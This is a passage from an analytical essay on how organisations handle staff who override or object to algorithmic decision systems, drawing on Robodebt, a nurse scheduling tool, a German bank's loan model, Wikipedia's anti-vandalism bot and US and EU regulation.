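The bank could instead assess the officer's reasons before anyone knows whether the applicant will repay. A reviewer would read the letter and the officer's note within a few days, and the bank would pay a small bonus if the reasons were good. A twenty-minute review costs 15 euros at the officer's hourly rate, while a good override earns the bank 500 euros on average. The bonus would also reward officers who had good reasons to decline someone the model would approve, which payment by results can't do. The mock jurors' response to the second look suggests that evaluators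 give credit for care they can see.

Reviewers may still mark officers down for departing from the model's recommendation, as the managers in the laboratory did. The bank could reduce that risk by hiding the recommendation from reviewers and asking them only whether the loan was sensible given the file. None of these experiments tested such a scheme, and officers would soon learn what reviewers like to read. The bank would have to compare the approved reasons with later repayments to check that it was rewarding good judgement rather than good writing.

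## Objections to the system itself, and staff who stop objecting

At the invented bank, the risk department commits to only one loan when it accepts an override. To accept the loan officer's written complaint about ten applicants whose insurers pay late, it has to admit that the model has a fault, that a committee approved the model anyway, and that officers have probably turned away good applicants for years. The manager who reads the complaint may have sat on that committee.

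The officer's evidence can also look weak. Suppose the bank has 500 officers who each handle 200 files a year, and that in 2% of files the officer can see that the model has misjudged the applicant. If a fault doubles that rate to 4%, the average officer will see eight such files a year instead of four, but even without the fault about 25 of the 500 would see eight or more by chance. A manager who gets a complaint about eight files can't tell whether the model is faulty or the officer has had an unusual year. Across all 100,000 files, the fault would raise the number of misjudged applicants from 2,000 to 4,000, far more than chance could explain. But officers don't see their colleagues' files, so only the bank can make that comparison. Each officer may also keep quiet because they expect someone else to complain.

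Some objections need much less evidence. If the model counts an insurer's late payment as the applicant's own, the officer can use a single file to prove that the fault exists, though not how many people it affects.

### Four ways to answer an objection

The risk department could approve the ten applicants and leave the model alone. This would take little effort, look generous and satisfy the person most likely to complain again. But the model would keep marking down applicants whose insurers are late, including those who don't know that a letter would help. At naviHealth in 2021, a supervisor did even less, telling staff who complained about a reviewer to keep documenting their cases.

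The organisation may also call the complaint a training problem and send the officer on a course about the model. Sometimes the officer has misunderstood the model, but the risk department can't know that until someone has checked the files. A manager may instead try to discredit the officer by saying that the officer overrides the model more than most, gets on well with applicants and has never liked the model. Those claims may be true, and they would be a reason to read the ten files carefully, but they have no bearing on whether the insurers paid late.

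To investigate, the bank would find the borrowers it approved whose insurers pay late, and compare their repayment with that of other borrowers who had the same scores. Someone who had no part in choosing the model should do the work. Of the four replies, only an investigation could prove the officer wrong, though it costs more than a course.

### How Robodebt calculated debts

Australia's Robodebt scheme is an unusually well-documented case of managers continuing to use an automated system after receiving objections to it. The scheme ran from July 2015 to November 2019, according to the Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A*. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through Centrelink, used it to look for people who had under-reported their earnings while on benefits.

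The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) describes the method, known as income averaging. The department took the figure for a person's annual earnings from the tax office and divided it by 26 to get a fortnightly average. It compared this average with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. Where the average was higher, the department inferred that the person had under-reported their income and asked them to prove otherwise. If they couldn't, it demanded repayment of the benefits they would have lost had they earned the extra income.

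A hypothetical worker earns 2,000 dollars a fortnight for half the year, 26,000 dollars in all. She then loses her job and claims benefits for the other 13 fortnights, correctly reporting no earnings. Averaging spreads her 26,000 dollars across the whole year, at 1,000 dollars a fortnight. If the benefit is 500 dollars a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned, the department would conclude that she was not entitled to any benefit and demand repayment of all 6,500 dollars, although she owes nothing.

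Averaging is accurate for someone who earns the same amount every fortnight, but many people on benefits don't, because they move in and out of work. The worker could clear the debt with payslips, but the scheme went back as far as the 2010–11 tax year, so she might need payslips that were several years old. The department presumed its own calculation was correct and left the person with the least access to records to disprove it.

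### What staff reported, and how managers answered

Public servants objected to the robodebt scheme before it began, and Macdonald (2023) lists their warnings in *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. In November 2014 David Mason, an acting director at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, called the proposal "flawed" because the law required officials to assess earnings fortnight by fortnight. Two of his colleagues wrote in January 2015 that it would need new legislation or was probably unlawful. At Human Services, an assistant director worried that nobody had tested the idea with policy, legal or outside experts. Her director agreed but felt pressed for time.

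The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee in March 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor the legal problem. The National Anti-Corruption Commission later found that Mark Withnell, a general manager at Human Services, had intentionally misled officials at Social Services while the two departments were preparing the proposal.

Colleen Taylor worked on individual files under the scheme as a compliance officer in Queensland. In early 2016 she wrote to her supervisor and the department's compliance help desk that staff had to ignore evidence that people owed nothing and raise the debts anyway. "We are being asked to commit a fraudulent act," she wrote. A single file proving there was no debt, together with an instruction to disregard the proof, would have been enough to justify her objection.

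A help desk tells staff how to apply a procedure, so it is poorly placed to judge whether the procedure is lawful. In February 2017, Taylor emailed the head of the department, Kathryn Campbell, about the "very dramatic change" in how officers calculated debts, because she was concerned that colleagues were misleading Campbell. The exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, includes an email with the subject line "Respectful correction to Message from the Secretary". Taylor retired that July. The Canberra Times reports that her warnings, in which she described the government as stealing from the most vulnerable, went unheeded.

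Managers did respond to bad publicity. In January 2017 the department paused the online system to fix problems people had had with its rollout, and later restarted it with averaging still in place. This was equivalent to approving the officer's ten applicants, because the department improved how people dealt with the calculation without changing it.

An outside investigation didn't stop the scheme either. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who examines complaints about federal agencies, concluded in April 2017 that the system was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. Yet Macdonald lists Wilson among those who had raised concerns in January 2015, when she emailed colleagues about the "smoothing process". Two years after doubting the method as a proposal, she was defending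 it as government policy. The commission found serious corrupt conduct by Withnell and Wilson but none by the other four people it investigated, including Campbell. It referred nobody for prosecution, because key admissions weren't admissible in a criminal trial.

The scheme ended soon after the Solicitor-General advised the government in September 2019 that aspects of averaging broke social security law. The government later cancelled the debts based on averaging and repaid what it had collected on them. The Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that averaging had often produced wrong results and did not calculate income as the law required. In *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, Australia's prime minister, Albanese, quoted the Commission's description of the scheme as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal".

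The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023) recommends that the agency consult frontline staff while it designs new programmes, and that senior executives spend some time in frontline jobs. It also recommends that managers have a process for reviewing staff feedback and responding to it. The duty to respond may matter most, since Taylor had emailed a supervisor, a help desk and the head of the department, and her emails still didn't get the rule changed.

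Robodebt used a fixed rule rather than a model trained on data, so anyone with a set of payslips could check its result by hand. A learned model is harder to challenge because it gives a probability, and one applicant who repays doesn't prove that an 88% chance of default was wrong. An officer who objects to such a model needs many cases or some knowledge of how it uses its data. Managers could therefore disregard a fault in a learned model even more easily than the one in Robodebt, because only a statistician can demonstrate it.

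The managers' behaviour didn't depend on the kind of software. The staff who saw the contrary evidence had no power over the calculation, and the senior officials who could change it had proposed or defended it. Each month they waited also added to the debts the government would have to cancel. But Robodebt is famous because the objectors were right. Complaints that managers investigate and correctly reject don't lead to public inquiries, so the case can't show how often objections deserve to succeed.

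### Nurses and the Timpani scheduling tool

Most disputes of this kind never reach an inquiry with the power to demand documents. HCA Healthcare, a US hospital company with about 100,000 nurses, uses scheduling software called Timpani in more than 130 hospitals. According to the Mexican newspaper El Financiero, the software plans staffing 30 days ahead from forecasts of patient demand and nurses' preferences. HCA developed it with the data-analysis company Palantir, though HCA says its clinical and nursing leaders led the design.

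In November 2026 the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, published the report *AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026), which includes nurses' complaints about Timpani. Nurses said that the tool had made them work six days in a row, ignored requests for time off and once left an intensive care unit severely short of staff. A psychiatric nurse in Missouri, whom Wells and Park call Luke, said that nobody at his hospital could change a published schedule. He said that a team in Nashville controlled it and that staff could reach the team only through the app. The report opens with a composite character, Susan, who spends a week looking for someone able to override the schedule and ends up working a shift she had asked not to work.

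HCA replied that nursing leaders at its hospitals can change or override schedules when patients' needs require it. It said nurses get 98% of their shift preferences and can request changes or swap shifts in the app. It also argued that comments from 16 people affiliated with a union are not a reasonable way to measure the tool's effect.

The number comes from eight focus groups the researchers held between April and June with 16 registered nurses in six states. They also ran a workshop for about 60 nurses in September, which HCA's figure excludes. All the participants belonged to National Nurses United, a union with more than 225,000 members. *The Nurses Union Breaking Ranks to Fight AI in Hospitals* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes the union as one of the earliest and most forceful labour opponents of AI in its members' workplaces. Nurses who are happy with Timpani were probably less likely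 to take part.

HCA is therefore right that the focus groups can't show how well Timpani works across its hospitals, and the researchers accept that they can't tell how common these experiences are. But if leaders at even one HCA hospital can't change the schedule, HCA's account of who decides is not true everywhere. Luke's hospital may be an exception, or its leaders may be able to change the schedule without staff knowing that they can. HCA could settle this by publishing how often leaders at each hospital changed a schedule after Timpani had issued it.

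HCA's 98% figure is compatible with most of what the nurses said. At that rate, a nurse who works 12 shifts a month and has a preference about each would be refused about once every four months. A million shifts would produce 20,000 refusals, more than enough for 16 people to have had bad ones. The figure could even rise if nurses gave up asking for days off, because requests they don't make can't be refused. It also doesn't measure safe staffing, since a ward can be short of nurses on a day when everyone got the shift they wanted.

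Nurses from HCA hospitals protested outside Palantir's Tampa office in December, mainly over staffing. WGCU's *HCA nurses protest at Tampa tech firm* (2026) quotes Amanda Hollingshead, an emergency nurse in Florida, who said Timpani schedules fewer staff at the start of the day and creates partial shifts that leave gaps at busy times. She said the nurses push back a lot. In a union survey of 256 nurses who use Timpani, respondents linked it to shifts with too few staff or the wrong mix of skills. Palantir didn't comment on the protest but had earlier called the union's claims baseless and said its software helps hospitals and prevents deaths.

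The survey is larger than the focus groups but has the same selection problem. It also can't separate the effects of the software from those of the budget. If HCA cut staffing levels when it introduced Timpani, nurses would have seen the same gaps whatever the software recommended. A better test would compare planned staffing with the number of patients who came, before and after each hospital adopted the tool. HCA should have the records for this. The nurses have given good reasons to investigate Timpani, but they haven't shown that it made staffing worse overall.

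Employers who question how representative objectors are should also consider how else they would hear about a fault. A union is one of the few places where a nurse in Missouri can learn that a nurse in Florida has the same problem. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses secure AI protections from HCA* reports that nurses at 17 HCA hospitals had already negotiated a say over new technology. Employers could still question how representative a complaint from those hospitals was, because it would come from union members.

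### Silence and workarounds

Staff who think objecting is useless or unsafe can follow the system and keep quiet, or use a workaround to avoid its effects without openly disagreeing. The organisation's records may show both as adherence.

Staff who think objecting is useless need a different response from staff who think it is unsafe. A promise not to punish anyone won't persuade a nurse who has complained three times and heard nothing, and a quick reply to every complaint won't help a nurse who expects to lose her job for complaining.

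Black Book Research, a market research firm, polled 202 US nurses in August 2026. TechTarget's *Nurses dissatisfied with AI implementation, feel 'watched' by AI* reports that only 38% felt safe overriding AI, and 49% used workarounds to reduce alerts. A third were less willing to report a near miss, which is a mistake caught before it harms a patient. The poll also covered some likely causes: 56% thought managers treated AI output as objective even when it lacked context, 57% had to write extra documentation to explain exceptions, and 51% said their employer used data from AI systems in performance reviews or coaching.

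The poll is reasonable evidence that many nurses hold back, but its percentages are rough. Even if Black Book had picked the nurses at random, the margin of error on a sample this small would be about seven percentage points. Nurses with strong views may also have been more likely to answer. Some of the 62% who didn't say they felt safe may have been unsure, and nurses who are less willing to report a near miss haven't necessarily hidden one.

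The poll suggests how a drop in reporting could mislead a hospital. Suppose staff catch 30 near misses a month on a ward and report 20 of them. If a third of the nurses stop reporting, and they had filed a third of the reports, managers will see about 13. A manager who has just installed an AI alert system could easily mistake that fall for an improvement in safety. Just over half of the nurses in the poll also said they had changed the timing of their notes or the order of care to avoid negative flags. On a ward where many nurses do this, the timestamps will make the software's recommended order look more workable than it is.

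Staff may hold back even where the employer denies that they have anything to fear. In CalMatters' *Kaiser nurses say technology is making their jobs — and patient care — worse* (2026), seven current and former advice-line nurses at Kaiser Permanente, a Californian health care provider, said that managers criticised calls longer than 15 minutes and that Kaiser uses software to predict each day whether nurses are being unproductive. One nurse took a call from an elderly woman who had just learned she had terminal cancer and needed someone to talk to. The nurse wanted to comfort her but stopped herself because she feared a lower monthly score and a reprimand.

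Kaiser says it doesn't use average call time to assess performance. Another nurse, a union steward, said managers had called colleagues into meetings about their call times, but she hadn't seen anyone dismissed. If Kaiser's account is accurate, the first nurse cut her call short to meet a standard that Kaiser didn't use. Either way, the patient got a shorter conversation, and Kaiser couldn't tell from the call's length that the nurse had wanted to stay on the line.

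### Invented reasons at a German bank

Staff who cannot override an algorithm's recommendations may hide their disagreement from customers as well as managers. *‘Let Me Explain’* (Mayer, van den Broek and Karačić, 2025) describes a German bank with about 135,000 employees. Mayer followed the bank from January 2019 to January 2025, observing work for about 31 days and speaking to 55 loan consultants and 15 customers.

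Before 2017 the consultants decided on loans themselves and could, for example, approve a borderline applicant at a higher interest rate. Then the bank handed these decisions to a machine-learning system, hoping for more consistency and fewer defaults. Consultants now entered the customer's details and clicked a button marked "make a decision". If the system rejected the loan, it listed the reasons in a page of bullet points, and the consultant had to explain the rejection to the customer.

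The consultants often couldn't make sense of those reasons. One described a customer with an above-average income and no debts whom the system had rejected for an "unstable financial situation". Rather than admit their confusion, consultants kept the screen turned away and made up a more familiar explanation, such as a poor credit history or a new income threshold because of inflation. "How should the customer know?" one of them asked. Mayer and colleagues call this practice masking.

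The consultants mainly feared looking redundant. If customers learned that software made every decision, they might apply online instead, and one consultant worried about "rationalizing myself out of the equation". To keep looking like experts, the consultants had to defend decisions they thought were wrong.

In one meeting that Mayer observed, a consultant blamed a rejection on the customer's credit history. When the customer said he had no outstanding debts, the consultant insisted that there must be an entry he didn't know about, and the customer gave up, puzzled. An invented reason like this can lead someone to try to correct a credit record that has nothing wrong with it, while the real cause goes unexamined. Sometimes the system gave low income as the reason when the consultant could see that the customer's income was above average. A typing error or a fault in the model might have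 caused that contradiction, and either would have been worth reporting. Consultants who substituted their own reason hid the contradiction from the customer, who had the most motivation to pursue it.

The research doesn't establish how many of the rejections were mistaken, or whether defaults fell. The system may have predicted repayment better than the consultants did, in which case some of their disagreement was unfounded. The false explanations would still be harmful, because they kept the bank from finding out which disagreements were justified.

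Customers gave the bank little warning. Most applied for a loan only once or a few times over several years and assumed that the consultant knew best. Some who doubted the explanation went to a competitor without complaining. Harvard Business Review's *When Employees Are Held Accountable for AI-Generated Decisions* (2026), a later article on the same research, adds that several customers who asked follow-up questions had noticed the consultants' uncertainty. By Mayer's last visit in 2025, managers were worried that customers would see no point in a bank with branches and personal advisers.

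Mayer and colleagues found a different outcome at a plant-breeding company, where machines had taken over seed sorting. The seed sorters couldn't override the machines either, because the machines separated the seeds as soon as they assessed them. At first the sorters also made up reasons, usually telling the supply chain managers that a rejected batch had poor colour. But these managers dealt with the sorters all the time, and they complained that "colour" didn't help them decide which country each batch would suit.

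The sorters began to study the machines' images for patterns that might predict late or uneven growth. They reviewed the images with the supply chain managers in weekly meetings and ran small projects to check the patterns against results in the field. Sometimes they learned that the machine had been right. One sorter said he would disagree with the machine about a batch and then hear from buyers that the seed was good. The loan consultants seldom got that kind of correction, because the bank couldn't see whether rejected customers would have repaid.

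## Disagreement used to correct the system

The seed sorters at the plant-breeding company treated their disagreements with the machines as information. Seen this way, an override is an observation about the algorithm as well as a decision on one case. The loan officer's approval, for example, also gives the bank a hypothesis to test, which is that people whose insurers paid late repay more often than their scores suggest.

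The officer may be wrong about that, so a bank that treats disagreement this way has to keep enough of the officer's reasoning to check.

### From an override to a revised model

The bank starts by recording the score, the recommendation, the model version, the officer's decision and the reason for it. The reason should be specific enough to check, such as a note that a health insurer paid seven months late and that both missed payments date from those months. A code such as "compensating factors" is easy to count but too vague to check. The officer should write the reason on the day of the decision, before anyone knows how the loan turned out.

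*The adherence gap*, an article by Afresh, which sells ordering software to grocers, gives an example of how much a short code can leave out. The software recommends 14 cases of strawberries, but the produce manager orders six. The back room holds nine cases, but the screen shows four because nobody recorded an oversized delivery. Those nine are soft and will last two days instead of five. Last week's sales of 40 cases came from a price promotion, which the software treated as ordinary demand. Thursday's lorry has also been late in three of the past four weeks. A dashboard would show one override, but the grocer has four faults to repair, probably in four different places.

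Nobody can work out the manager's reasons from the size of the change either. The stock count, the soft fruit and the promotion are reasons to order less, but an unreliable lorry could be a reason to order more. If the software simply learned to recommend six cases, its next recommendation would be wrong once someone corrected the stock count.

The bank then has to track whether the loans are repaid. The model gives applicants who score 604 an 88% chance of repaying, so it predicts 12 defaults among 100 of them. If those with an insurer's letter really have a 95% chance, about five will default. If the model were right, five or fewer defaults would happen only about 1.5% of the time, so that result would strongly support the officers. With 20 loans the evidence is much weaker, because even if the model were right, there would be one default or none about 29% of the time. One officer could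 take a whole career to see 20 such applicants, but a bank with 100,000 files a year will see 100 if one file in 1,000 is of this kind.

If the bank follows up only overrides, it won't learn about cases in which an officer saw a letter and declined the applicant anyway. A colleague should therefore also re-read a random sample of the files in which officers followed the model, preferably without seeing the recommendation. Reviewing 500 files at 30 euros each would cost 15,000 euros. If the model misjudges 2% of applicants in ways that are visible in the file, the reviewer will find about ten errors. A review can't prove that a declined applicant would have repaid, but the bank could lend to a few randomly chosen applicants near the cut-off and see whether they repay. It would lose an average of 200 euros on each such loan to someone who scored 604.

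Analysts can then look for patterns by reason, product, branch or source of data. But if they test 40 reason codes at the usual 5% significance level, about two should look significant by chance even if the model has no faults. They should therefore check any pattern against the following year's loans before anyone rebuilds the model.

Once a fault is confirmed, the bank can repair the model, the data or the lending rule. It could add a field for late insurers, or ask the credit bureau to stop recording an insurer's delay as the borrower's. It could also tell officers to ask every applicant who has missed payments on a medical bill whether an insurer was late, which would help applicants who hadn't thought to bring a letter.

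Officers also need to know what changed, or they may correct for the same fault twice. Suppose the revised model ignores delays by insurers, which adds 18 points to the affected scores. The applicant on 604 now scores 622 and passes the 620 cut-off. Another applicant's score rises from 590 to 608, which still fails. That score already accounts for the insurer's delay, but an officer who hasn't heard about the revision may read the applicant's letter, allow for the delay again and approve a bad loan.

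### What US bank supervisors expected

For 15 years, US bank supervisors expected banks to do much of this. In April 2011, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued joint guidance usually known by its Federal Reserve number, SR 11-7. The FDIC adopted the guidance in 2017 and includes the text in its *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2024).

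The supervisors took overrides to indicate that a model had limitations or was in some way not working as intended. They asked banks to document overrides, evaluate the reasons and track the results. They considered a high rate of overrides, or overrides that consistently improved on the model, "often a sign that the underlying model needs revision or redevelopment".

*When Should Your Team Override AI?* (Atanassova, Khan and Khan, 2026) proposes that teams measure both how often they override recommendations and how often those overrides are correct. Different combinations of the two suggest different fixes. Of the two, a high override rate is the weaker sign of a faulty model. The car-parts retailer's managers overrode nearly half of the recommendations, mostly wrongly, so the rate alone would have made a fairly good model look bad.

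| | Overrides mostly right | Overrides mostly wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Many overrides | Revise the model | Find out whether staff distrust it or have a different goal |
| Few overrides | Look for similar cases that staff let through | Leave the model alone unless a sample of accepted cases shows faults |

Atanassova and colleagues build the two measures into a routine with five stages: co-sensing, co-framing, co-deciding, action and feedback, and trust reconfiguration. The routine is meant to help a team avoid both automation bias and algorithm aversion, so it corrects how much the team relies on the system. The invented bank also wants to correct the system itself. The routine draws on earlier research, and its two worked examples, a credit-scoring system and a customer-service assistant, illustrate it but don't test it. A team that never overrides the system can't use the second measure,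 because it has no overrides to check.

In the 2011 guidance, the supervisors warned that a model's users are less likely to challenge results that benefit them, and tend to concentrate on whatever affects their measured performance or pay. Loan officers who earn a bonus on every loan, for example, have little reason to question an approval. Suppose the model wrongly declines 20 applicants and wrongly approves 20 others, and officers override 15 of the wrongful refusals but only three of the wrongful approvals. Anyone who reads only the override log will conclude that the model is too strict, but loosening it will add bad loans. The supervisors wanted banks to seek criticism from outside the business line as well, and to test an adjusted model in parallel with the original, comparing both sets of forecasts with actual outcomes.

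Controls on overrides can hide evidence of problems with a model. *SR 11-7 Compliance*, advice to banks from the consultancy Anaptyss, recommends that managers approve routine overrides and that frequent or high-impact ones go to senior managers or a committee. It also suggests an alert when the override rate passes 5% in a quarter, since this may point to a deficient model. But if officers disagree with the model in 6% of cases, and the approval requirement deters them from overriding it in a quarter of those, the recorded rate will be 4.5%, too low to trigger the alert.

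The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's new letter doesn't mention overrides. It keeps the comparison of a model's output with real outcomes, and suggests that a bank may need to adjust or rebuild a model that is persistently inaccurate. But a bank can make that comparison without asking officers why they disagreed. It would then know that the model was wrong about some applicants, but it wouldn't know about the insurers.

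The new guidance, which isn't binding, is also narrower. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than 30 billion dollars in assets. Its definition of a model excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules, so it wouldn't cover a calculation like Robodebt's. OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that announced the change, also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance for examiners on credit scoring. The new guidance doesn't cover generative AI or AI agents, but the agencies said they planned to ask for information about how banks use them. Banks can still analyse overrides, but this guidance no longer gives them a reason to.

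### Wikipedia's editors and ClueBot NG

Wikipedia is a well-documented example of people changing a system by objecting to it. The University of Colorado's *The rise of the bot boss* describes a study by Jason Thatcher and four colleagues, published in *MIS Quarterly* in January 2026. They examined the 2010 introduction of ClueBot NG, a program that removes vandalism from the English-language encyclopedia. The bot undid edits itself instead of recommending that someone else do so, so contributors who disagreed could contest its decisions only afterwards.

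The researchers analysed weeks of public debate among editors, developers and Wikipedia's leaders about whether to approve the bot. Editors couldn't change the software, but they could take their complaints to the committee that decided what the bot was allowed to do, and the committee could raise them with the developers. In response, the developers refined the bot's rules, limited its authority and created formal ways to challenge its decisions. The University of Colorado reports that error rates fell over time. They might have fallen somewhat anyway as the developers finished their work, and a study of one bot can't separate that effect from the effect of the complaints.

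At the time, the bot caught about 70% of the edits identified as vandalism. That figure doesn't count the good edits it removed by mistake, which can be numerous even when the error rate is low. Suppose 700 of 10,000 edits are vandalism and the bot removes 490 of them. If it also removes 1% of the 9,300 good edits, or 93, about one in six of its removals is wrong. The developers could raise the bot's threshold for removing an edit, but more vandalism would get through. Editors should have as much say as developers in how much vandalism to accept to spare a good edit.

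Some complaints were much easier to settle because a developer could trace the mistake to its cause from a single report. On Wikipedia's *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), a user asked about an edit that the bot had labelled possible vandalism. A developer explained that the bot had probably failed to recognise HTML colour codes, which set the colours on a web page, and promised a fix once the parser, which reads an edit's code, was complete.

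Another user complained that the bot's warning was harsh and didn't make clear that contributors could reverse the bot's action. The user had also worried that trying again would make the bot treat them as even more of a vandal. People who gave up because of the same worry would have left no objection, and their edits would have looked like correctly removed vandalism.

Newcomers are especially likely to give up. reframe[Tech], a German project on algorithms and the public interest, cites researchers who found that the proportion of Wikipedia newcomers editing in good faith had stayed constant, while the share whose contributions were undone, often within seconds, had risen rapidly. Bots were only part of the cause, since the German-language Wikipedia also struggled to keep its editors, even though it didn't allow such tools to delete contributions on their own. But when a correction process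 depends on complaints, most of the complaints come from people who stay, and an experienced editor may never see the mistakes a bot makes with beginners.

Correcting the bot instead of switching it off let Wikipedia keep the benefit of its speed. The bot went down four times in the first half of 2011, for days or weeks at a time, and Geiger and Halfaker (2013), in *When the Levee Breaks*, used those breakdowns as natural experiments. The time taken to undo edits almost doubled during them. People eventually undid the bad edits that the bot would have caught, but readers saw them for longer.

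Debates of this kind are routine on Wikipedia. *To Automate or Not?* (2024) used large language models to analyse 2,155 requests for permission to run a bot, and identified ten themes in the discussions, covering the technology, how users experience a bot and how the community governs it. An employer could copy the committee and the public replies, but staff would still risk more than a volunteer who objects under a username, because they depend on the employer for their pay.

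### Recommendations that anticipate staff

An organisation can also use past overrides to predict future ones and change its recommendations in advance. Sun, Zhang and colleagues did this in *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* (2022), a study of warehouses run by Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer. An algorithm recommended a box for each order, and workers sometimes switched to a larger one. Some switched because they had information the algorithm lacked, others because they found a tight packing plan too difficult or slow to carry out.

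The researchers trained a model to predict which orders workers would move to a larger box, then had the algorithm adjust its instructions for those orders. In a randomised trial, the share of these orders that workers moved to a larger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their packing time fell by 4.5%. The reduction in packing time matters more than the rise in adherence, because any algorithm can raise adherence by recommending what staff were going to do anyway.

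An algorithm can also use workers' views before it makes a recommendation. *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* (Kawaguchi, 2020) reports a field experiment at a business that runs drinks vending machines. Workers were more willing to follow recommendations about which drinks to stock when the algorithm took their own sales forecasts into account. This might be because the forecasts improved the recommendations, or because people like advice that includes their own input. Zalando's trials, published in 2024, tested which overrides to block, but not whether the algorithm could learn from them.

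Afresh recommends that grocers treat rising adherence to its software's recommendations as early evidence that financial results will improve. It reports average adherence of 94% across more than 12,700 departments that use the software, and argues that adherence depends almost entirely on the system. But former naviHealth staff said managers pushed them towards the algorithm's discharge dates, and grocers could put similar pressure on their own staff. Adherence is useful evidence about the software only if staff are free to reject its recommendations, and grocers should still check waste and sales.

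Predicting what staff will do is fairly safe in a warehouse, where the worst result is usually an oversized box. At the bank, a model trained to predict officers' decisions would copy their prejudices along with their knowledge. Suppose 100 applicants from each of two neighbourhoods score just below the cut-off, and all are equally likely to repay. Officers approve 20 from the neighbourhood where most of them live and five from the other. If the bank trains its next model on those approvals, the model will favour applicants from the officers' neighbourhood in every branch.

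Training the model on repayments rather than officers' decisions is better, but the bank still sees repayments only from applicants who were approved. If it has records for only five borrowers in a neighbourhood, and each had a 95% chance of repaying, there is about a 23% chance that at least one defaulted. A single default would make the neighbourhood's default rate look like 20% when the underlying risk is 5%. Before using the override log, the bank should compare how often officers override the model for different groups with the same scores. When an officer overrides the model because of a verified fact, such as an insurer's late payment, the bank should add that fact to the model and collect it for every applicant.

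### When the log is hard to read

Some override logs record few useful reasons. Suppose a bank's officers override the system 1,000 times in a year and choose "other" as the reason 400 times. Some will have been in a hurry, but others may have had a good reason that wasn't on the list. A fault the bank doesn't know about is quite likely to be recorded under "other", because it has no code. Removing the option would only push those cases into the wrong categories.

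If officers have to add a short note, someone can read all 400 notes in under seven hours, at a minute each. Thirty notes that mention insurers would justify a new code. If the notes are blank, the bank will have to ask the officers while they still remember the cases.

Other overrides reflect the officer's working conditions more than the applicant's merits. An officer may turn down someone the model would approve because the file is thick and it is late on a Friday. The bank has no repayment record to check in these cases, but the time of the decision might reveal the cause. If such refusals become more common as the queue grows, as overrides at Zara did when managers had more prices to set, private information is unlikely to explain them. The bank should keep these decisions out of the model's training data and use them to reconsider the officers' workload. The warehouse workers also chose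 larger boxes partly for convenience, and the algorithm became more useful when it allowed for that.

A search for patterns will also miss a correct objection to a very rare fault. Suppose the bank's software swaps the day and month in dates from one foreign credit register, so that a debt repaid on 3 April appears to have been repaid on 4 March, before it was taken out. The software rejects the record as false and marks the applicant down. This happens in three of the bank's 100,000 files each year, and one officer notices. Three applicants are too few to show up in an average, and the other two officers may never look at the dates.

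A programmer could reproduce the fault from that one file, much as the bot's developer traced a mistake to colour codes. The bank therefore has to read the notes as well as count them. A note that describes how the software went wrong deserves a check even if it is the only one, whereas a note that an applicant "seemed reliable" is worth little until many similar notes have proved right. If each check takes an hour at 45 euros, the bank could investigate 200 notes about software faults for 9,000 euros, which is what it loses on a single default.

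## The right to disagree in law and in labour contracts

The hypothetical bank investigates its officers' notes voluntarily. If it ignored the notes or punished the officers for writing them, the officers would need a law or a contract to rely on.

A rule can give staff permission to override a recommendation, which bars the bank from disabling the approval button. It can also give them the time, training, information and authority they need to use that permission, and protect them from punishment when they do. An officer who has permission but no time will seldom find the insurer's letter, and even one who finds it may decline the applicant if overriding could lead to punishment. Legislators have been much more willing to permit overrides than to protect the staff who make them.

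### The EU AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, including many used in employment, education, law enforcement and credit assessment. If the invented bank were in the EU, its credit model would probably be high-risk. The Act divides the oversight duties between the provider, which supplies the system, and the deployer, which uses it.

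The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output and stay aware of automation bias. Those people must also be able to disregard, override or reverse the output "in any particular situation", and to stop the system. The bank's software would therefore need a working override button. But Article 14 does not cover adherence targets, so a manager could leave the button in place and tell officers to use it in no more than 1% of cases.

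The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them "the necessary support". It doesn't say how much time overseers should have for each case, and it preserves the deployer's freedom to organise its own resources. A bank would cite that freedom to defend a short review, while an officer could reply that nobody can oversee a system without time to read the file. The officer's argument is reasonable, but the article's wording doesn't settle the question. Neither article protects overseers from dismissal or discipline.

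An organisational chart can give staff the authority to override an algorithm even where managers discourage them from using it, as happened in the Polish employment offices. Yet according to IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, companies often assume that such a chart proves they have proper oversight.

*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the law for focusing on providers, which leaves it poorly equipped to deal with design and context as causes of automation bias. A provider can display a warning about over-reliance, but it can't control how long the queue is at a bank that uses its system. The paper also discusses how hard it would be to enforce a duty to make people aware of a bias.

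The Act makes following the output harder than rejecting it for one kind of system. When software identifies a person remotely from biometric data such as a face, the deployer may not act on the match until at least two qualified people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work. Where the requirement applies, a person who doubts the match only has to withhold confirmation, whereas in most of the workplaces described so far, the extra work fell on whoever disagreed.

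Article 26 also requires a deployer that has reason to think a system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights to tell the provider and the authorities, and to suspend the system's use. A nurse's written warning about the system as a whole could give a hospital that reason. But the duty belongs to the hospital, and the article gives the nurse no way to make it act.

None of this applies yet. The duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amending law, the AI Omnibus, came into force a few days earlier and postponed them. The National Law Review gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for stand-alone systems, including those for credit and employment. For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*.

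### The Platform Work Directive

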